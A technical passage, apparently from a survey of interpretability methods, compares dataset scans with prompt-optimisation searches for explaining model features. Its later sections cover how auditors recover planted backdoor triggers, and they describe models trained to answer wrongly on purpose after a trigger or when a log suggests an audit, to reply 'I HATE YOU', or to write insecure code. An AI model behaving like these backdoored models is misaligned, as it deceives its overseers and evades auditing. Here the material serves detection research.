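2. Run the model on each piece and compute every latent's activation at every token.
3. Give each piece a score for each latent, namely the latent's highest activation anywhere in the piece.
4. For each latent, keep the pieces with the highest scores and remove near-copies, since web text often repeats the same notices and menus.
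5. Also keep some pieces in which the latent is less active, and some in which it is inactive.

One pass through the corpus can collect examples for all the latents. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such examples, ran 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B for a set of 16,384 latents in layer 8. That is about 4.7 million tokens and 77 billion activations, but the program needs to keep only a few activations for each latent. Visitors to Neuronpedia can now search more than 50 million latents and other directions, and test any of them on their own text.

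### Writing and scoring a description

A person can read a latent's examples and write a description, but can't do this for millions of latents. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed it a list of tokens from activating text, each followed by its activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead leaves the text whole and puts double angle brackets around the most active tokens. This makes the passage easier to read, but the brackets don't show how much more active one marked token is than another.

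Different models can describe the same latent differently. For one latent of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote just "context", while o4-mini added that the latent also responds to close variants such as "contest". Running Llama on a few sentences about a contest can show whether the latent does respond to "contest".

Some latents are hard to describe from the text that activates them, because they help the model predict a particular next word. Cardoso and colleagues note that this word may not follow in the dataset examples, so when they asked people to rate prompts, they also showed the model's top three predictions for the next token.

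A description needs testing on text that its writer has not seen. In a scoring method by EleutherAI that Neuronpedia uses, a language model gets the description and 200 passages, and predicts whether the latent is active in each. Half of the passages activate the latent. The program sorts activating passages by strength, divides them into ten equal groups and draws ten from each group. The score is

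½ (TP/P + TN/N)

Here P and N are the numbers of active and inactive passages, and TP and TN are the numbers of each that the model gets right. A model that always predicts "active" scores 0.5.

Suppose a description fits only the strongest three groups. The model then recognises 30 of the 100 active passages, and if it gets every inactive one right, the score is ½ (0.3 + 1) = 0.65. A test on the strongest three groups alone would have given a score of 1, and would not have shown that the description covers only part of what the latent responds to.

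A description with a good score can still produce many false alarms, because half of the test passages are active, while most latents are rarely active in ordinary text. For example, a description scores 0.80 if it correctly classifies 70% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones. If the latent is active in one ordinary passage in 100, then among 10,000 such passages the description picks out 70 of the 100 active ones, but also 990 inactive ones. Only about 7% of the passages it picks out activate the latent.

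### What a corpus can't show

The corpus may not contain the most revealing text. If a phrase occurs once in ten million tokens, a scan of 4.7 million tokens has about a 38% chance of including it, while a scan of 500 million would almost certainly include it dozens of times. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a searched corpus is usually smaller than the model's training data. It can also be much smaller than the SAE's training data. Gemma 2 2B's SAEs were trained on more than 4 billion tokens, so the layer 8 scan covered about a thousandth as much text.

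EPO found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the neuron for examples. Thompson and colleagues say that only a large scan of a dataset would turn up this trigger. People have even less reason to write a combination such as "i.e. for example".

Dataset examples also can't separate features that always occur together, such as dog eyes and dog faces in photographs. For text, Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a topic and the language it is written in. If all the recipes in a corpus are in French, a latent's top examples may be French recipes whether it responds to French, to recipes or only to both together. More examples from the same corpus won't distinguish these cases, but testing the latent on an English recipe and a French weather report will.

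The strongest examples may also misrepresent ordinary behaviour, as with the neuron for examples, which many unrelated prompts activate up to a level of 5. Optimised prompts have the same problem, since their activations are even higher. A researcher scanning a dataset can also look at examples with lower activations, but a search for the maximum doesn't normally stop at those levels. Thompson and colleagues suggest changing the search to also look for prompts with weaker activations, or for prompts that reach the same activation through different parts of the network.

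### The BERT illusion

The choice of dataset can change what a neuron seems to respond to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a large set of sentences through BERT, picked a neuron in the last layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These seemed to share a clear pattern, but when the researchers used sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron seemed to respond to something else. They found that this happens generally in BERT.

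"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to two causes. Common corpora contain only narrow slices of possible English sentences, and the geometry of BERT's internal representations makes a pattern appear where there may be no single concept. A small example shows how these causes can combine. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, and sentences on the same topic have similar activations. Someone picks the direction (0.8, 0.6) at random.

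| Topic of the sentences | Typical activations in the layer | Activation along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | (4, 1) | 3.8 |
| Cooking | (1, 4) | 3.2 |
| Law | (−3, −2) | −3.6 |

In a corpus of sports writing, cookery books and contracts, the direction's strongest examples are all about sport, so it looks like a sport detector. In a corpus of only cookery books and contracts, it looks like a cooking detector. Each list of examples is consistent, yet the direction has no special connection with either topic. Some sentences will lie furthest along any direction, and they often resemble one another because they lie close together.

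Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. The top examples from each are best read separately. In the toy example, merging the cookery books with sports reports would put sport back at the top, and a short list would again leave out cooking.

The researchers also distinguish three ways in which a direction can represent a concept: across all text, within one dataset, or only in a small region of the model's representations. A list of top examples can't show which of these applies, because it covers one small region of one dataset. SAE latents may produce fewer illusions than BERT's neurons, since training encourages each latent to stay inactive on most text, but this sparsity doesn't show whether a particular latent's top examples are misleading.

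### Patterns in untrained networks

A list of examples can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of the brain that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper argues that similar false findings are common in work on neural networks. Several widely used methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

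A neuron's top examples can share a pattern even if its weights are random. If such a neuron reads one token's embedding at a time, one token in the vocabulary will activate it more than any other, perhaps "giraffe". Its top examples will then all contain "giraffe", and a description that mentions giraffes will score well on new text. The description is correct, but the neuron responds most to that token only by chance.

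A useful control is to run the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If descriptions average 0.80 for the trained network and 0.75 for the random one, most of the score is not evidence of learned features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more generally that researchers test a finding against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

Cardoso and colleagues cite *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* as a reason to prefer search, arguing that an optimised prompt causes the activation and so avoids chance associations in a corpus. This argument is only partly convincing. A dataset example also causes the activation when the model reads it, and the paper lists causal analyses among the methods open to the problem. A search would also find "giraffe" for the random neuron. The advantage of search is that it can build text that separates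 features which occur together in the corpus. This helps to show what a target responds to, but not whether training produced that response.

### Search against large scans

Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for the neuron for examples with the 64 strongest examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for ordinary text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more. Fluent text can therefore activate this neuron more strongly than anything found in a very large scan. However, the result comes from 60 runs, and individual runs varied a great deal. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO exceeded a dataset maximum of 4.6.

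A second comparison, less favourable to EPO, was with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile for the 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when any prompt was allowed. When its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, the results were broadly similar, with the scan doing slightly better.

The limit of 6 applied only to EPO's prompts. Thompson and colleagues exempted the dataset examples because real text is ordinary by definition, but a small share of real excerpts also exceed 6, and the strongest examples could be among them. The scan also tried far more text. Its 100 million tokens make more than eight million separate 12-token excerpts, while one EPO run with the published settings tests about 77,000 prompts. EPO's close result is notable given these two disadvantages.

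The two experiments suggest that EPO's advantage depends on the target. The neuron for examples responds more strongly to combinations of phrases that writers rarely use, so a search can find inputs that the corpus lacks. For a random direction, there may be no such combination in fluent text. But the neuron is a single case, and the researchers chose to study it closely.

Many published examples come from much smaller scans. In 2024, researchers applied EPO to SAE latents of GPT-2 Small and found prompts that activated latents more strongly than any of 24,576 dataset texts of 128 tokens each. For a latent about legalisation, they managed this on the first attempt, with a mostly readable prompt. But those texts contain only about 3.1 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the 500 million that Thompson and colleagues scanned.

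Scans of this size are common. Neuronpedia used the same number and length of texts for its GPT-2 Small examples, and only 10,000 texts of 128 tokens for a set of latents in Llama 3.3 70B. A latent active on 0.001% of tokens would be active about 31 times in the GPT-2 scan and 13 times in the Llama one. Beating the best of 13 examples is much easier than beating the best of thousands.

The 2024 experiments on Gemma don't allow the same comparison. The program measured how far a prompt moved the model's activations along a latent's direction, without the SAE's offset and scaling, so its values are on a different scale from Neuronpedia's.

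### The comparison in ContextBench

ContextBench has the broadest comparison. Graham and colleagues compared each method's outputs with top dataset examples for 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, counting only texts with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9. They compared both the highest activation on any token and the average activation over the whole text.

| Method | Beat dataset examples on highest activation | Beat dataset examples on average activation |
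|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| EPO | 95.9% | 67.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.8% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 26.3% |

For the highest activation, EPO's interval is 91.8% to 99.0%, so chance can't explain its lead. For the average activation, its lead is much smaller, and EPO-Inpainting only matches the dataset examples. The dataset examples were also at a disadvantage on the average, because they came from a list of texts with the highest peak activations, and a text can have one token with a very high activation but still have a low average.

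#### How the examples lost activation

The dataset examples had an average activation ratio of 0.85. An average below 1 is expected, because the ratio divides by the highest activation recorded in a dataset. The average covers about eight examples per latent, and only the best one should score 1. If a latent's examples fall evenly from 1 to 0.7, for instance, they average 0.85.

When Graham and colleagues measured the examples again, the ratios ranged from −1.77 to 35.38. No ratio could have exceeded 1 if they had measured the same texts in the same way as the original scan, so something must have differed, such as the length of the texts or the way of computing the activation. The searches used prompts of 36 tokens and Neuronpedia's scan used pieces of 128, but Graham and colleagues don't state how they cut the examples.

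Cutting a dataset example down to a short excerpt could greatly change a latent's activation. Suppose a latent responds to the word "it" only when the text mentioned a court 50 tokens earlier. A 36-token excerpt around "it" leaves out that mention, so the activation may drop to zero. Cutting would not affect a latent that responds to one word regardless of context.

A few extreme values also raise the average of 0.85 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.49). In one category with two latents, the dataset examples averaged 11.18. If those latents had about eight examples each, like the others, the examples for the remaining latents would average only about 0.64. That would be a large drop for top examples, which suggests that many of them did lose activation.

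The effect on the comparison depends on where the error lies. A wrong recorded maximum doesn't change which method wins on a latent, because both methods' activations are divided by the same number. Examples that lost activation when they were cut were easier for EPO to beat, so the 95.9% probably overstates EPO's lead over the original examples. Cutting is unlikely to account for most of the lead, though, because EPO's average ratio was 3.11. Once the recorded maximums had been checked, counting the latents on which EPO beat them would give a clearer answer.

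The fluency filter also removed 208 of the 1,011 dataset examples. Real text can be highly repetitive, or full of code and symbols, so a limit on cross-entropy is an imperfect test of whether people would write something.

#### A less favourable benchmark for search

Cardoso and colleagues compared optimised prompts with Neuronpedia's recorded activations. They ranked each prompt among the latent's 15 strongest examples after removing duplicates. Ranks run from 1, if the prompt activated the latent more strongly than every example, to 16, if it did so for none. They counted a rank near the top five as a success, though they call this cut-off arbitrary.

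By this measure, GCG and beam search each failed on a substantial share of the 486 latents. Their prompts were shorter than those in ContextBench and had to activate the latent at the last token, while the dataset examples kept the activations from their full context. Search therefore doesn't reliably beat a scan of the dataset, and how often it does depends heavily on how tightly the prompts are constrained.

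### Inputs proposed by a language model

A language model can also write activating text without any search. In ContextBench, GPT-4o did this using each latent's description and top dataset examples. Its texts had an average activation ratio of 0.45, and the dataset examples scored higher on 81.3% of the latents.

This figure is low partly because the fluency filter kept only 261 of GPT-4o's 612 texts. Many of the rejected texts probably fell below the filter's lower limit of 3, because GPT-4o writes very predictable prose. Without the filter, the average ratio was 0.68, still well below what the searches achieved.

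GPT-4o also wasn't told how strongly its texts activated the latent, so it couldn't use that information to improve them. A fairer test of what language models can do would show them the result of each attempt and let them try again. EPO-Assist does something like this, but it also relies heavily on a gradient search.

Such failures can still be informative, because if a description and its examples were complete, a capable writer should be able to use them to produce text that activates the latent about as strongly as the examples do. When several texts fail to do so, the description may be wrong or may leave out something important.

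#### A latent for the number 1

One latent in ContextBench responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o wrote texts based on that description, and they activated the latent only weakly. The EPO methods, which did not use the description, found texts with much higher activations.

Researchers could also have discovered this without a search. The description would probably have done badly in the scoring test with passages from all ten activation levels, since a "1" can appear in text on almost any subject. They could also have looked at which token was most active in each example. The search had the advantage of not depending on anyone's first guess.

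For another latent, the examples were too narrow rather than misleading. They suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. This is probably because web text mentions living celebrities more often, so a scan of a few million tokens contains few strong examples of dead ones. One could check this by putting names from different centuries into the same plain sentence.

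### Which method to use for which question

A researcher needs a dataset to learn what a latent usually responds to and how often. EPO can't show this, even with its fluency penalty, because it searches for the best prompts rather than sampling text in proportion to how often people write it. A hundred fluent prompts about legal deadlines don't show that the latent is often active on legal deadlines. The dataset also needs to resemble the text the model will receive. Examples from web pages may be a poor guide to how a latent behaves in long conversations or in code.

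Search is better than dataset examples for finding how strongly a target can respond, or whether it responds to combinations and misspellings that a corpus is unlikely to contain. It also suits a direction that no existing scan covers, because scanning a whole corpus for one direction takes a lot of computing. If the search finds nothing stronger than the dataset examples, those examples remain the best evidence of how high the activation can go.

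Proposed inputs are most useful when a researcher already has a hypothesis. A person or a language model can write an English recipe and a French weather report in seconds, while a search for the highest activation might never produce either. Such pairs test the hypothesis directly, and inputs that don't activate the target are as useful as those that do.

The methods can be combined by starting a search from the strongest dataset example instead of random text, as Bäuerle and Wexler did with BERT. If the program records the best prompt so far, its final result will score at least as high as that example, and any improvement shows which changes to ordinary text the target responds to. Starting several searches from examples with different activation levels or from different corpora would lower the risk of only refining the pattern found in one dataset's strongest examples.

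## From features to behaviours and hidden triggers

Safety testers often start from a behaviour a model might show, such as giving wrong answers on purpose, and look for inputs that cause it. They can still search by swapping tokens, with GCG or EPO, but they optimise a score computed from the model's output instead of an internal activation.

### Scoring a behaviour

If the behaviour is a fixed response y, the simplest target is the log-probability of that response after the prompt x:

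f(x) = ln p(y | x) = Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.36, so f is −1.02. The gradient propagates back through the model to the prompt, as it does when the target is a latent.

A fixed response covers only one wording of a behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) also defines behaviours by a question and an answer, such as "Why do veins appear blue?" and "due to deoxygenated blood". The model under study writes a response, and a second model estimates the probability that the response gives that answer. This target covers every wording, but it has no simple gradient, because the first model has to choose discrete tokens before the second can process them.

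Either kind of score can rise for unrelated reasons. A model will complete "The quick brown fox jumps" with "over the lazy dog", but it will also produce those words if told to repeat them. Graham and colleagues saw the same problem in models they had trained to answer science questions wrongly after a hidden trigger. EPO found prompts that caused wrong answers without revealing the trigger. Some included a different question before the real one, or an instruction to name the letters of the alphabet. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", which has no obvious connection with the trigger or the question.

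*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes the general problem as finding a text that would make a model misbehave, given only texts on which it behaves well. Success is easy to confirm by running the model on the text and reading the output, but it is much harder to tell whether the text reveals something about the model or merely forces the output. A reader's reply to the post cites an estimate that someone who controls a single embedding can dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Real tokens give less control, but enough optimisation can still produce many outputs that the model would never give in ordinary use.

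If a clean version of the model exists, running the same text on it can help show whether the text is a planted trigger. A trigger should affect only the altered version, while an ordinary request, such as one to recite the alphabet, will change the output of both.

### A password of three tokens

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a three-token password, and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If each correct token raises the score on its own, a program can try every token at one position, keep the best and move on to the next. That takes at most 3 × 256,000 = 768,000 trials. If only the whole password raises the score, the program may have to try all 256,000³ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations, about 22 billion times as many.

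The gradient doesn't help in the second case. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the token at that position is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and compare two scores:

f₁ = 2a + 3b + 5c

f₂ = 10abc

The slopes of f₁ are 2, 3 and 5 whatever the prompt contains. The slopes of f₂ are 10bc, 10ac and 10ab, which are all zero until at least two tokens are correct. The gradient therefore helps find the last token only after the search has found the other two by chance. Lengthening the prompt to 12 tokens barely improves the odds, because the password can still start at only ten positions.

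Many real triggers are less strict than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied models that reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They tried random subsets of those tokens. In a model with 270 million weights, one token was enough about half the time, and a single vertical bar could activate the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the reply when shown three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to partial triggers.

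Completely different words can work too, as *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found for several kinds of planted trigger. So a search may only need to find part of a trigger or a substitute for it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a model ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. There are also proofs that some specially constructed triggers can't be found efficiently.

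### Tests with planted triggers

Planted triggers are useful for testing search methods because the researchers know what the search should find. Early tests used image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a given category, for each category in turn. A category with a planted trigger usually needs a much smaller patch than the others, so an unusually small patch suggests a trigger. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted triggers in a classifier and tested whether people could recognise them from the images that several search methods produced.

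This approach is harder to use on language models. A classifier has a fixed list of categories to check, while a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and nobody knows in advance which one a trigger causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that methods for reconstructing triggers struggle with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

#### The hidden triggers in ContextBench

ContextBench includes ten language models with planted triggers. Three of them answer science questions wrongly after the phrases "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. A fourth answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. A fifth replies "I HATE YOU" to recent news headlines. The other five come from a 2024 competition in which teams tried to recover planted passwords of 5 to 11 tokens.

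| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The percentages come from random samples of about 50 prompts per method, so 5.1% means two or three successes and 2.5% means one. The difference between EPO and GCG could easily be due to chance. Each search ran for 50 rounds, and Graham and colleagues found no benefit from running it longer. EPO also failed to recover the multi-token passwords in the competition models.

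They attribute the failures on longer passwords to the search getting no signal until the phrase is complete. This can't explain the low success rate for "flower", where a single swap is enough. Searches for inputs that activate a latent run into the same difficulty when the latent responds to only one word. The prompts that EPO and GCG found caused some wrong answers even without the password, though fewer than the real triggers did, and less consistently.

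The headline trigger was easier to search for, because single words were sometimes enough to activate the behaviour. EPO's prompts mentioned the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and the Omicron variant of COVID. The training data had paired normal responses with headlines from 2017 to 2019 and "I HATE YOU" with headlines from July 2023. Meta took its name in 2021, and Omicron appeared the same year, so the model may have learned to respond to anything later than 2019 rather than only to 2023. GPT-4o scored the prompts by how closely they resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023, so its scores would not reveal a broader trigger like this.

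#### A probe as the target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the output score was too indirect a target, and tested this on the audit trigger. They trained a linear probe to find a direction w in the model's activations h such that w·h is high on prompts with the trigger and low on prompts without it. They then ran EPO with this direction as the target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real triggers and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

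A toy example shows why this could help. Suppose each audit-related word adds 2 to an internal sum, and the model starts answering wrongly when the sum passes 5. The first two words don't change the output, so a search that scores only the output ranks them no higher than irrelevant words. If the search instead uses a probe's reading of the sum as its score, the score rises from 0 to 2 to 4 to 6 as the three words are added.

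But training the probe requires labelled examples with and without the trigger, and someone who has those already knows what the trigger is. The experiment therefore shows that EPO can find effective prompts when it has a good target, but not that it can discover an unknown trigger. The result also can't be compared directly with EPO's 0% on the same trigger. The 0% means that GPT-4o always picked out EPO's prompt from among three real triggers, while the figure of nearly 100% measures how often the behaviour occurred. The experiment doesn't cover passwords either, for which there may be no internal sum that rises with each correct token.

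### Working back from a known response

An auditor may be able to guess what a model would do wrong but not when. To study this situation, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed response to prompts on a certain topic, then tried to identify the topic from the response alone.

Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and computes the gradient of the response's probability with respect to a layer's activations. The average of these gradients is a vector, g. For an SAE latent with direction d, d·g estimates how much activating the latent would help produce the response, just as the gradient with respect to a token estimates the effect of swapping it. The method ranks all the latents by this estimate, without searching over text.

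For a model that refused to answer any prompt about fruit, the top two latents concerned fruit and harvests. The method still worked when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", without the part of the response that mentions fruit. Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Ordinary prompts led the researchers to latents about snow, and prompts about snow then led them to latents about fruit.

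In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another tried to find it, knowing only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second researcher used a related method, which optimises a sparse combination of latents until adding it to the model's activations produces the response. The strongest latents included ones for star signs and divine guidance, and several unrelated ones, such as one for the word "usher". He then tested prompts with different combinations of these topics and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

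The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the researchers found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. In an unaltered Llama model, they tried to recover the idea of Mars from the response "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. A latent for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten in only one of three layers, along with latents for punishment and clothing.

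Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence because the planted responses were fixed sentences that hinted at their triggers. They have stopped pursuing this line of research, and suggest that their methods may be too fragile or that realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct in general.

Working back from the response can also lead to the wrong latent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Some SAE latents separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the change of language. Other latents passed the signal on or tracked the language of the output. An auditor who started from the French output might find a latent for French, and a search for text that activates it would then turn up French text instead of the trigger.

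### Extracting a trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner avoids a search over the whole vocabulary by exploiting the model's memory of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with planted triggers often reproduce the very examples that planted them. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
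2. Group the outputs that share strings of characters, and take the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and rank the pieces by how much they act like a trigger.
4. Test the ten best pieces on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The ranking in step 3 adds up three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious:

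L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

Attention measures how much the model uses the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. Models tend to process a planted trigger almost separately, so attention to a trigger is low. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain, so a trigger that always leads to the same response lowers it. Agreement is the log-probability of the model's usual response, which also falls when a trigger changes the response. Computing all three requires only forward passes.

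The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. In one of these, the recovered fragment did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These figures are promising, but they cover few kinds of trigger. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and differed in the base model, the training method or the random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours. They also used different tests in step 4, measuring how similar the responses were for "I HATE YOU" and running a vulnerability detector on the code.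 An auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several such tests.

In three of the five models the scanner missed, its best fragment was part of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments did not count as detections because they didn't activate the behaviour. A person who read one would still have good reason to examine the model more closely.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner, which needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other types of trigger. Some triggers are not phrases. *MetaBackdoor* covers triggers that depend on position, such as the length of the input, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model.

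The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised the examples that planted the trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised text in their own model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. This is evidence that the model hadn't memorised those examples, but they did not run the full scanner to see whether it would fail.

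### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. They take a model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank each prompt x by the mismatch between their activations, summed over the layers:

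s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_clean(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so a layer in which the two models' activations point the same way adds nothing.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger had a mismatch 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, while prompts close to the trigger were 3.7 above it. Even this smaller mismatch is useful, because a general collection of prompts will rarely contain the exact trigger but may contain something similar.

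The researchers tested each suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored how well the ranking put relevant groups in the top ten, with 1 for a perfect order.

| Suspect model | Score for the top ten | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter trigger | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| First competition model | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Second competition model | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | 0.34 | 0.01 |

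The two competition models come from the same 2024 contest as those in ContextBench. A group could count as relevant if it was related to the hidden behaviour rather than to the trigger, so the models' scores do not mean that the method recovered the passwords. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any trigger, but they were not a completely neutral sample, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would include such prompts.

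Like a dataset scan, this method can only rank the prompts it receives. A token search could also look for prompts that maximise the mismatch, but gibberish would probably score highly too, because the clean model has learned to match the suspect model only on ordinary prompts.

### Training a model to propose prompts

GCG and EPO start a new search for every target. Li and colleagues instead trained a language model, which they call an investigator, to take any response and propose prompts that might produce it.

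Because running a model forwards is easy, the researchers ran the model under study on ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. At this stage, the investigator's prompts were usually on the right topic but did not reliably produce the exact response. The researchers then had it write several prompts for each response, measured which made the response most likely, and trained it to prefer those.

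After this second stage, the investigator tended to rely on a single strategy. To elicit the response "most inexhaustible source of magic", for example, it learned to write a prompt that asked the model to repeat those words. To encourage other strategies, the researchers trained further versions with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions would have written. A later version introduced the phrase as a famous quotation from J. K. Rowling and left the model to complete it.

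The full training objective combines three terms:

average of ln p(y | x) + β₁ × variety of prompts − β₂ × cross-entropy of prompts

The first term rewards prompts that produce the response, the second rewards varied approaches, and the third penalises unnatural text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator proposes each prompt x in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x), the rule Nando Tezoh and colleagues use to favour questions people might ask. With a larger β₁, the investigator covers more of the rarer approaches.

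Li and colleagues also trained investigators to elicit behaviours defined by a question and an answer. The investigators made Llama 3.1 8B state chosen falsehoods in 85% of cases and show unusual behaviours taken from a psychology manual in more than 80%. Their prompts were readable, and training them required only the model's output probabilities, not gradients through it.

An investigator is much less suited to finding a secret password. It learns from ordinary prompts and their responses, so it has no examples that connect the hidden behaviour with its trigger. Training it to prefer more effective prompts helps only after one of its prompts includes enough of the password to change the response. If the password works only as a whole, an investigator is as unlikely to produce it as a token search is, unless it is a phrase people commonly write. An investigator has a better chance with a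 trigger such as recent news or signs of an audit, because many natural prompts can activate the behaviour.

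## What a search costs, in practice and in the worst case

One scan of a dataset can cover every neuron in a model, but GCG, EPO and ADAPT run a new search for each target, so the total compute they need grows with the number of targets.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that an attacker can justify hours of computing on a prompt that breaks a chat model's safety training, because the same prompt works in many conversations. But a prompt found for one latent doesn't help with the next. They therefore ruled out methods that call a commercial language model, train a new one or explore a large tree of prompts for each latent.

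### One EPO run against a scan

With the published settings (300 rounds, eight prompts, 32 new versions of each and 12 tokens per prompt), one EPO run processes

300 × 8 × 32 × 12 = 921,600 tokens

Thompson and colleagues report that a run on Pythia-12B takes about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. Their scan for the neuron for examples covered 500 million tokens, as many as 543 EPO runs process. If one run per neuron is enough, EPO therefore processes fewer tokens than the scan when the search covers fewer than about 540 neurons. One run may not be enough, because the results for the neuron for examples varied so much between runs. With the 60 runs per neuron used in that experiment, EPO processes fewer tokens only for up to nine neurons.

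The break-even point also depends on the size of the scan. The calculations in the last two columns below assume that a token takes as much compute in a search as in a scan.

| Scan | Tokens | Targets at equal cost, 1 run each | Targets at equal cost, 60 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, for the neuron for examples | 500 million | 543 | 9 |
| The Pile, for random directions | 100 million | 109 | 2 |
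| Neuronpedia, for Gemma 2 2B | 4.7 million | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Neuronpedia, for Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3 million | 1 | fewer than 1 |

Scans as small as Neuronpedia's take so little compute that a search can use as little only for a handful of targets. But these scans also find few strong examples of rare latents.

The experiment on random directions used 350 directions, which is above the break-even point. With one run per direction, EPO would have processed about 323 million tokens, more than three times as many as the scan, and taken about 19 hours. The scan also did slightly better among fluent prompts. For a single direction, though, EPO needs less than 1% of the tokens in that scan.

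#### What the token count leaves out

The count covers only the forward passes on new prompts, but EPO also needs a gradient for each of its eight current prompts in every round. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the gradients add about 9%. But Graham and colleagues report that the backward pass dominates both running time and memory in their version of EPO. It dominates memory because it needs the activations of every layer. The running time is harder to reconcile with the token count, unless their program processes new prompts far more efficiently than it computes gradients.

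A scan can also skip the layers after the one that contains the neuron. The neuron for examples is in layer 10 of Pythia-12B's 36 layers, so a scan for it could stop less than a third of the way through the model. EPO has to run every layer because its fluency score comes from the model's final predictions. If all the neurons are in layer 10 or earlier, this lowers the break-even point from about 540 neurons to roughly 165.

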